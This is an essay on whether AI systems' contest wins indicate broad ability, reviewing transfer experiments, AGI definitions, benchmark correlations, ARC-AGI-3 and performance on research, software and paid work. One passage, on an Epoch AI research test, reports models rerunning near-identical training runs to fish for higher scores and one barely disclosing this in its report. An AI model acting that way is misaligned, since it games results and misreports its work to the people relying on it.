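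The researchers trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one form of a problem and tested them on every form. The models improved a great deal on the form they had practised, but training on networks or programs did not reliably help with the plain-language version. Larger models transferred no better, and results were similar for mathematics and physics problems.

A second experiment found a benefit that the first had missed. All versions of the model got the same number of training steps.

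| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Score on plain-language problems |
|---|---|
| 80 steps on plain language | 69.8% |
| 40 steps on networks, then 40 on plain language | 78.2% |
| 40 steps on plain language, then 40 on networks | 43.1% |

Practice on networks had helped the model learn the plain-language version faster. Bransford and Schwartz argued that tests given straight after training miss this kind of benefit in people. But the gain depended on the subject, as the same approach raised a model's score on mathematics problems from 38.5% to 43.5% and made almost no difference in physics (55.5% against 55.0%).

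Researchers have also given models Duncker's tumour problem. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour when it was given the problem alone. When it first read the story about the general, it proposed the right answer, converging rays. It went back to the injection when unrelated stories accompanied the general's, but proposed the rays again when given a hint to consider the earlier stories.

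Much like GPT-3, people fail without a hint and often succeed with one. Even if GPT-3's training text included the answer, GPT-3 had not learned it well enough to give it without a hint. In another case, it matched all the main parts of a story to those of a problem but couldn't turn the match into a workable solution. Novick and Holyoak describe the same difficulty in people, who can see an analogy without being able to adapt it.

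In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell questioned whether such results were general. They gave people and OpenAI's models puzzles about strings of letters, such as what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd", and then repeated them with the alphabet reordered. People still did well, but the models did much worse. The researchers who had tested GPT-3 replied that the new puzzles mostly required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models did badly. GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when it was able to write and run programs. The dispute is hard to settle with such puzzles because a wrong answer could come from miscounting or from missing the analogy.

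Training a language model on games and puzzles is the closest equivalent of teaching children chess. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Tian Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The model then did better on American mathematics contests. This looks more like far transfer than anything in the chess trials, but the study again compared the trained model only with the untrained one. Random rewards can also improve a Qwen model's mathematics, so the gain might not come from the logic puzzles.

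### Learning from another model

In some experiments, practising a skill in one subject does improve it in many others. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempt at a problem and a teacher model assigns a probability to each fragment the student chose. Training then makes the student favour the fragments to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did.

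Li and colleagues trained student models only on mathematics problems, yet the students also got better at programming and came close to their teachers' level. Their science scores also rose if the teacher was good at science, but fell if the teacher was worse at it than the student. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved, so the students were evidently not learning answers.

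These results held mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. With an unrelated teacher, the student improved mostly in the subject it had practised, even when that teacher was stronger.

These experiments have no close parallel in human tutoring, since a child who is corrected only in mathematics doesn't pick up the tutor's chemistry. But the teacher model already had the other skills, and the student model shared its origins. The experiments therefore show how easily a skill moves between related models, not that practising mathematics creates skill in programming.

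Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) isolated the effect of practice by skipping pre-training in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*. They fine-tuned models from random parameters on either 3.2 million worked answers to mathematics questions or 2.6 million worked programming answers. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters then solved 43% of AIME 2024, and a programming model with 14 billion solved 51% of a set of LiveCodeBench problems. Qwen3-14B-Base, which had full pre-training but none of Huan's mathematics practice, solved only 13% of AIME 2024.

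Pre-trained models still scored 8 to 20 points higher after the same practice. But the models without pre-training resemble the first of Sutskever's two students, who only practises. They show that a middling contest score can come from practice alone, without the broad reading that gives a language model most of its other abilities. It is unclear how far this extends, since solving 43% of AIME problems is far from winning an olympiad. The tests that Hassid and colleagues describe also cover only mathematics and programming, so they don't measure how narrow the models are.

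### People and networks on the same task

Most comparisons between people and models use results from separate experiments. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues gave 305 people and an equal number of small artificial neural networks the same lessons in the same order. The learners had to remember where each of six plants grew on a ring-shaped map in summer and in winter. A hidden rule linked the two places, so that every plant's winter place might be, for example, 120 degrees clockwise from its summer place.

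The researchers then introduced six new plants. The rule stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30 degrees for another, and shifted by 180 degrees for a third. Finally, they tested everyone on the first six plants again.

People started better on the new plants when the rule was closer to the old one. Compared with the group whose rule shifted by 180 degrees, the group with an unchanged rule was 1.33 standard deviations ahead and the 30-degree group 0.93. But when the 30-degree group returned to the first plants, it was more likely to use the new rule by mistake (an effect size of 0.53). The same pattern was more extreme in the networks, which forgot the old rule completely after a 30-degree shift but kept it after a 180-degree shift.

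Some people applied one rule to all the plants, so they learned faster but mixed up the rules more. Others treated each plant separately, so they remembered the first rule but gained less from it. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found interference in both brains and networks when two tasks were similar but not identical.

These networks have two layers and were trained only on plants and angles, so they are a poor guide to language models. Their results imply that a model should keep its old skills when it learns something very different, but training the Qwen model on mathematics did the most damage to distant tasks such as following instructions. One likely reason is that a language model responds to every request in the same general way, so learning to deliberate at length on mathematics also changes how it handles other tasks, such as writing emails.

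### Larger models

Most of these experiments used small models that anyone can download. Huan's and Hu's teams trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest they compared had 32 billion. The evidence on whether size helps is mixed. Hu and colleagues reported that larger models gained more in the subject they had practised, without a matching gain elsewhere. In the figures from Huan and colleagues, larger models forgot less. With one recipe for supervised fine-tuning, the index for tasks needing little reasoning was −166 at 7 billion parameters and −37 at 32 billion.

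Practice may also change small models more than large ones. Lin and colleagues did not train larger models on the planning task because those models already did reasonably well without training. If a large model's pre-training covered most kinds of work, contest practice can improve the model less and perhaps damage it less.

That is a guess, and testing it at full scale requires the base model, the list of practice problems and a lot of computing power. NVIDIA's before-and-after tests covered only programming contests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the base models for their medal-winning systems and could run the comparison on legal or medical questions, but outsiders can test only the finished product.

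## Three senses of general ability in AI models

People who disagree about whether a contest-winning model has general ability often mean different things by the phrase. Some mean breadth, the number of kinds of task the model can do. Some mean a common factor that makes models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. François Chollet means how little practice a system needs to master a new task.

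People who have general ability in one of these senses usually have it in the other two, because fast learners tend to become good at many things. But developers can make a model good at many things by training it on nearly everything, even if it learns slowly. A contest win can therefore be decent evidence of general ability in one sense and almost none in another.

### Breadth

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. The paper's list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test scores. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities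 and gave each 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
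| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals in the same year. A contest can affect only a few rows of this table. The mathematics row stops at calculus, so a model that solves olympiad problems gets no more credit there than one that can do the mathematics expected of a good school-leaver. Programming has no row of its own, and a programming contest counts mainly as on-the-spot reasoning. Full marks for both mathematics and reasoning would make up only 20% of the total score.

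GPT-5 scored zero on learning something new and keeping it, such as remembering a user's correction and applying it later without a reminder. A five-hour contest doesn't require that ability. Stronger models have come out since, so the score may be out of date, but contest results would not show whether it is.

An average also hides how serious a gap is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that on this definition the 2025 models simply fail, because they would have to match the adult on the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that in people a severe weakness in one ability usually damages the rest, and it recalculates the scores in a way that penalises gaps:

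overall score = (average of each ability's score^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = 0.5 it gets 49%. As p approaches 0, a single zero brings the whole score down to zero. The data don't determine which p is right, and choosing a low one means defining general ability as having no serious gaps.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a different list of ten abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The list includes attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, but not mathematics as a separate ability. They would give a system and a representative sample of adults with a secondary education the same unpublished tasks, then report the share of adults the system beats on each ability. A system below the median on even one of the ten would probably struggle with some real-world work.

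An olympiad medal would put a system ahead of nearly all adults on one kind of problem solving but give little evidence about the other nine abilities. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical so far, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

Breadth is also easy to confuse with level. Suppose a test has 16 questions, one at each of four difficulty levels in each of four subjects. System A correctly answers the two easiest questions in every subject. System B correctly answers every question in two subjects and none in the other two. Both score 8. A is general up to a moderate level, while B reaches a higher level but fails easy questions in half the subjects. A contest has only hard questions in one subject, so B could win one in a subject it knows, while A would score nothing.

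### Do human abilities fit machines?

We would not expect a person to be like system B. Someone who solves olympiad problems can nearly always read a bus timetable, because abilities are correlated in people and everyone gets plenty of practice at everyday tasks. Lists of human abilities rely on such assumptions, which may not hold for a language model.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three psychological tests for ten models. In one, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening a box that must be empty. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering those moves.

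The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text contained no new information. So people who score poorly on this test have usually forgotten something, while models that score poorly have usually failed to use information they had. Psychologists call the test a measure of working memory, but that doesn't describe the models' problem. The sample of eleven people is small, though the contrast is large.

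Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes further and calls it a category error to give models human intelligence tests. Reddy argues that the human categories reflect human limits, such as a small working memory and gradual forgetting, which language models don't share. The paper's experimental results contradict one another, so they can't support the argument.

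This argument is a good reason not to read a model's score as though a person had earned it, but a weaker reason not to use scores to predict other scores. Burnell and colleagues define each ability by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so, and accept that some human abilities may not matter for machines. Researchers can also drop the human categories and study which scores correlate across AI models.

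### A common factor among models

A common factor is a property of a population, so a single model or person can't have one alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for one by comparing how benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Across 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between models' scores on any two was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicted its rank on a benchmark in a different category almost as well as it predicted its rank on another in the same category.

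Epoch AI uses this pattern to make forecasts. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (index − difficulty)))

For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 155 should score about 73% and a model at 140 about 12%. Because the curves come from AI scores alone, the forecast doesn't depend on whether models think like people, though it does assume that the new model is like the old ones. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, and such a model could still win a contest.

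These correlations suggest that a contest win is more informative about a model than about a person, though they probably overstate the difference. Among people, contest skill correlated at roughly 0.3 with other abilities. Among models, the rank correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.68. As a rough estimate that treats this as an ordinary correlation, a model two standard deviations above average at mathematics should be about 1.4 above average at coding, or better than about 91% of models. Selection probably makes the figure for people too low, and the figure for models is probably too high.

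### Why the correlations are too high

The main reason is that newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Suppose four old models score 10 or 30 in mathematics and 10 or 30 in coding, in every combination, and four new models score 70 or 90 in each, also in every combination. The correlation between the two subjects is 0 within each group but 0.9 across all eight models. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary among children of all ages, because both increase with age.

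Some of the benchmarks Epoch AI compared span many years of models. One has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two in the same order.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time from the common factor in benchmark scores. He used principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models and five benchmarks, this first component captured 90% of the variation. When he subtracted the scores that each model's release date would predict, its share fell to 77%. So time explains part of the common factor, but most of it remained.

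Two other causes are harder to subtract. Companies train their models on much the same internet text, which could make the models strong and weak on the same topics. Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and train their models to do well on them. A rich company can do that for all the popular benchmarks, and its models will lead on all of them.

Krakauer also followed the common factor over time, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming.

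| Models released | Number of models | Share held by the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks the factor weakened as companies began to specialise, especially after reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in late 2024. The last row is weak evidence, because one unusual model out of four can change every correlation. The fall from 92% to 80% has slightly better support, but even that may partly come from the benchmarks, since the best models were nearing full marks on some of them and small differences near the top are mostly noise.

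These percentages also depend on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the largest component accounts for 63% of the variation in a set of four tests and 51% in a set of 40. So 64% on Krakauer's four benchmarks is not evidence of a stronger common factor than about half on a much larger set.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, analyzed a larger collection of benchmarks and found that the main component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The large weights in that component were all positive and similar in size. A set of practice papers for AIME, an American mathematics contest, had one of the largest. Contest mathematics was therefore a fairly good indicator of how a model ranked overall, at least among the general-purpose models in the data.

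A second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, and worse at understanding images and video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all OpenAI's.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham offers two explanations for the common factor. In what he calls the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and it is the only ability developers can raise, so any improvement shows up in all those tasks. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that do everything.

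Models' scores can look much the same whether training on one skill improves the others or companies work on each skill separately. Suppose there are ten skills, and three companies do 10, 20 and 30 units of work, each spread evenly across the skills. Their models rank in the same order on all ten, so the rank correlation between any two skills is perfect, although training on one skill did not improve any other. Now suppose a fourth company puts 10 units into contest mathematics alone. Its model wins the olympiad, because no rival put more than 3 units into that skill, but it comes last at the other nine.

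In the deep world, any model that won the olympiad would be the best at everything, so the fourth company could not exist. This is why the third premise of Argument A, that winning goes with wide ability among AI systems, is not safe even if past winners fit it. It may hold only as long as the companies that win contests also spend on everything else.

Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries to be stronger evidence, though they might do that even if skills did spread.

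The experiments that trained copies of one model on a single subject come closer to a direct test. In the deep world, practice on mathematics should have raised every score. It usually helped with mathematics and sometimes with programming, but had little effect or did harm elsewhere. The link between abilities therefore looks contingent, at least for small models. The general ability that comes from pre-training looks deeper. Burnham notes that early language models, trained only to predict fairly unselected web text, outdid specialised programs at many language tasks. A win that comes mostly from better pre-training should therefore be stronger evidence about a model's other abilities than a win that comes from contest practice.

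He also suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a model. The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted are a partial attempt. Scores on them rose with scores on standard benchmarks, but the tests also picked up differences that the standard benchmarks missed. Pattern puzzles like the ones they used are famous, though, so they may not have been new to the models.

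Even in a contingent world, developers could keep making models broader, but they would have to pay for every improvement separately.

### Speed of learning

Suppose two programs play a game equally well, one after 20 attempts and the other after 20 million. They have the same skill, but the first learned it far more efficiently. Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is this efficiency and that skill alone is poor evidence of it. A contest result shows the level an entrant reached but not how much practice it took. We can at least put an upper limit on a person's practice, because nobody at the olympiad is older than 20, but there is no such limit for a model.

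Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) to measure learning instead. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so in principle the solver has to learn it from the examples.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version of the ARC-AGI test, which consists of small games. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the aim. The designers avoided words, numbers and anything that resembles an existing game. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player who tries everything scores low. People could solve all the games, most of them in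 a few minutes. In March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly that changed. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a shorthand it had made up and used those notes to plan its moves.

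The July score matters most for contests because OpenAI won its AtCoder match that month with a model comparable to GPT-5.6. So a model that could outprogram the best people in the world was far behind ordinary people at working out simple games. This surprised OpenAI too, whose *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

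Part of the explanation was the software around the model. According to The Decoder, the official test discarded the model's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of cutting it off, the score tripled. ARC Prize replied that it uses one set-up without company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

Scores continued to differ between set-ups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports several models' scores with ARC Prize's standard software, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The OpenAI and Google models got their higher scores with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

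| Model | Highest ARC-AGI-3 score | Score with standard software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |

The right column depends on whether we are asking about the model or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, since that is what people use, but they admit that this is like calling someone more intelligent because they have a calculator. A person who had to forget their reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, so the standard score probably understates how well the models learn. Even that score rose from 7.8% to 70% between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2.

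### Practising for a test of learning

A test of learning stops working if the model has already practised what it is supposed to learn. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened to the first two versions of ARC-AGI. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model received the puzzle as a grid of numbers, yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, which nobody had told the model. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had models generate new puzzles, solve them and train on the checked solutions. Millions of such puzzles would cover most of the possible rules and leave little to learn during the test.

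If so, a high score on those versions has the same weakness as a contest medal. Outsiders also can't tell how much similar practice went into the ARC-AGI-3 results, although the designers made the games unlike each other to prevent such practice.

Independent entrants have made large gains through engineering. The winner of the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In 2026 four teams passed 85%, and the best reached 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model and run on limited hardware with no internet access. The system scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder credits many separate design choices rather than a single breakthrough.

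His agents did learn each game as they played, by testing guesses about the rules and recording the results in files. But some of the credit belongs to the person who built them for these tests. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Heavy practice may explain that score.

*PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned the rule well enough to use it in closely related tasks. Similarly, some of Wertheimer's pupils could find the area of an ordinary parallelogram but not of an unfamiliar shape.

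ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency only in actions. Reasoning between moves doesn't count toward the score, and ARC Prize spent about $19,000 running GPT-6 Astra through the games. The score also leaves out the model's earlier training text and practice. People bring years of experience to the games too, so there is no neutral starting point, but a count of actions can't show whether people or the model learned more from less experience.

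The games also don't test whether learning lasts. A model can work out a game's rules, win, and keep none of what it learned for the next user, because playing doesn't change its parameters. A person who spends an afternoon on the same game will still know something about it next week. A model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still get zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

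## How contest-winning AI systems do at other work

Employers judge a hiring test by how well it predicts job performance, and contest wins by AI systems can be judged the same way. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and over the next sixteen months researchers gathered a good deal of evidence on what later models could do at other work.

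A proper validity study isn't possible here. Hiring researchers compare thousands of people with different scores, but only a few companies build leading models, and by 2026 those models had similar contest scores. At least six systems got full marks on that year's olympiad problems, so those scores cannot predict which of the six will be better at something else. The evidence can still show how far someone would have been right, in July 2025, to expect the next models to be good at other things.

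### Mathematics and physics

After the 2025 medals, Junehyuk Jung said that AI was less than a year from helping with unsolved research problems, and he was right. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that some arrangements have more such pairs than he guessed. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

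In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had started with about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That is far below an olympiad score, but these problems, unlike olympiad problems, weren't chosen to be solvable by a strong student in an afternoon. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November.

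These results don't fully address Daniel Litt's doubt that AI could plan and stay consistent over months of research, because a model that settles a problem from one prompt has not had to keep a long project on course. But it may not need to if it can do in hours what takes a mathematician months.

Theoretical physics is a little further from the contests. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. Memory of published answers can't explain that score, but a physicist had already chosen each calculation and stated it precisely, as olympiad setters do.

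### Software

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability at software tasks as a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation times skilled people on each task, has an AI agent try each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^s)

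Task length is the time people needed to complete the task, and s sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of completing a task whose length equals its time horizon. With a time horizon of two hours and s equal to 1, it would have an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour one.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after the 2025 olympiad, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

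Progress since then has been faster than forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, though the plausible range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

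AI agents do much worse on the work that companies give them than in contests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November account of agents in the company's own research, shows this gap. The agents finished 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). METR's curve with s equal to 1 gives a 90% success rate for a three-hour task and a time horizon of 27 hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex jobs on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

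Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared company data with extrapolations from METR's benchmark. It found that the extrapolations overstated the length of task agents complete 80% of the time, and were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The company figures were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

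Naam's ratios probably overstate the gap. He discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of them, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, when an agent does a day's work in a benchmark but fails at half of three-hour office jobs, that is good evidence that the benchmark and the office jobs measure different things.

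Trials with human developers also gave less impressive results than the contests. In July 2025, the month of the olympiad medals, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers who had also taken part in the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, although the plausible range still included no effect. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This is another selection effect, and it probably made the measured benefit smaller, because AI likely helps most on the tasks they held back.

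The gains may be larger inside the AI companies. METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as finding that progress was at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the increase comes from AI agents.

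### Research without a set problem

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI models had to decide what was worth trying, which contest entrants never have to do. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch AI used a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

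On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. After adjusting for how much its method slowed training, Owen and Bye credit it with 15%, apparently from techniques it already knew. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs to get a higher score, since scores vary by luck. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then barely mentioned it in its report. Newer models that probably had the paper in their training text did better but still didn't match the original result, so thinking of the idea was not the only obstacle.

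Other tests gave similar results. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents improve a training score step by step without internet access. None of them invented a fundamentally new method, though the models differed widely in how carefully they chose and ran experiments. All five models also fell short of the target on FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents 12 hours to design their own machine learning experiments and ways of measuring them, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

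Judging ideas is harder still for the models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50% and would reach at least 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below chance.

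METR also asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and on the design task the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

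### Paid work, robots and a board game

In autumn 2025, two groups tested models on paid work outside research and got very different results. OpenAI's GDPval gave models office tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compared the output with another professional's work without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human work in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. The best agent finished 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

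The freelance projects were longer, and many required drawings, audio or video instead of documents. Both figures are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about current models. But they describe models from around the time of the 2025 medals, and despite those medals, AI could not do most paid computer work that autumn.

Steering a robot is very different from writing an olympiad proof. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, more than any other model tested.

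Epoch AI had models play the board game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook, a card database and a map, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly improved with practice and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. A person might need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers. Later models nearly perfected the ARC-AGI-3 games in autumn 2026, so newer models may learn this game better.

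### Why these successes don't prove transfer

Different models from the same company took the 2025 olympiad and disproved Erdős's conjecture. The later model had more training, on an undisclosed mixture of text and tasks. A student who wins a medal at 17 and proves a theorem at 27 is one learner, but the two models should not be treated as one.

Developers also train their models for work outside contests. Companies that sell coding agents have good reason to teach them programming, and reinforcement learning suits software as well as it suits mathematics. Practice on similar tasks can raise scores even on a benchmark meant to measure general progress. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks were cybersecurity contests, whose descriptions are public. A developer could therefore raise its model's time horizon by training it on similar contests.

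Steering the humanoid looks like the best candidate for far transfer, since it is an odd thing to teach a language model. But OpenAI doesn't publish its training tasks, so outsiders can't rule out that the model was trained to do it. Only a comparison of the same base model with and without contest practice would show how much that practice contributed. In the experiments on small models, contest practice did little to improve performance on distant tasks.

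### Distance or checkability

The results correspond only roughly to how far each kind of work is from the contests. The table gives the best result for each kind of work. The rows show a pattern, but they can't be ranked against each other because the units differ.

| Work | Distance from contests | How people check it | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems | Near | Proof, often by computer | 372 of about 4,000 solved or advanced |
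| Physics calculations | Near | Compare the final answer | 49 of 50 |
| Software benchmark | Fairly near | Run tests | Even odds at 27 hours of human work |
| Inventing a training method | Fairly near | Train a model and measure it | 15% of the human gain |
| Judging safety proposals | Further | Compare with experts' opinions | 60%, with 50% for guessing |
| Steering a simulated humanoid | Far | Watch the simulation | 61 of 100 |

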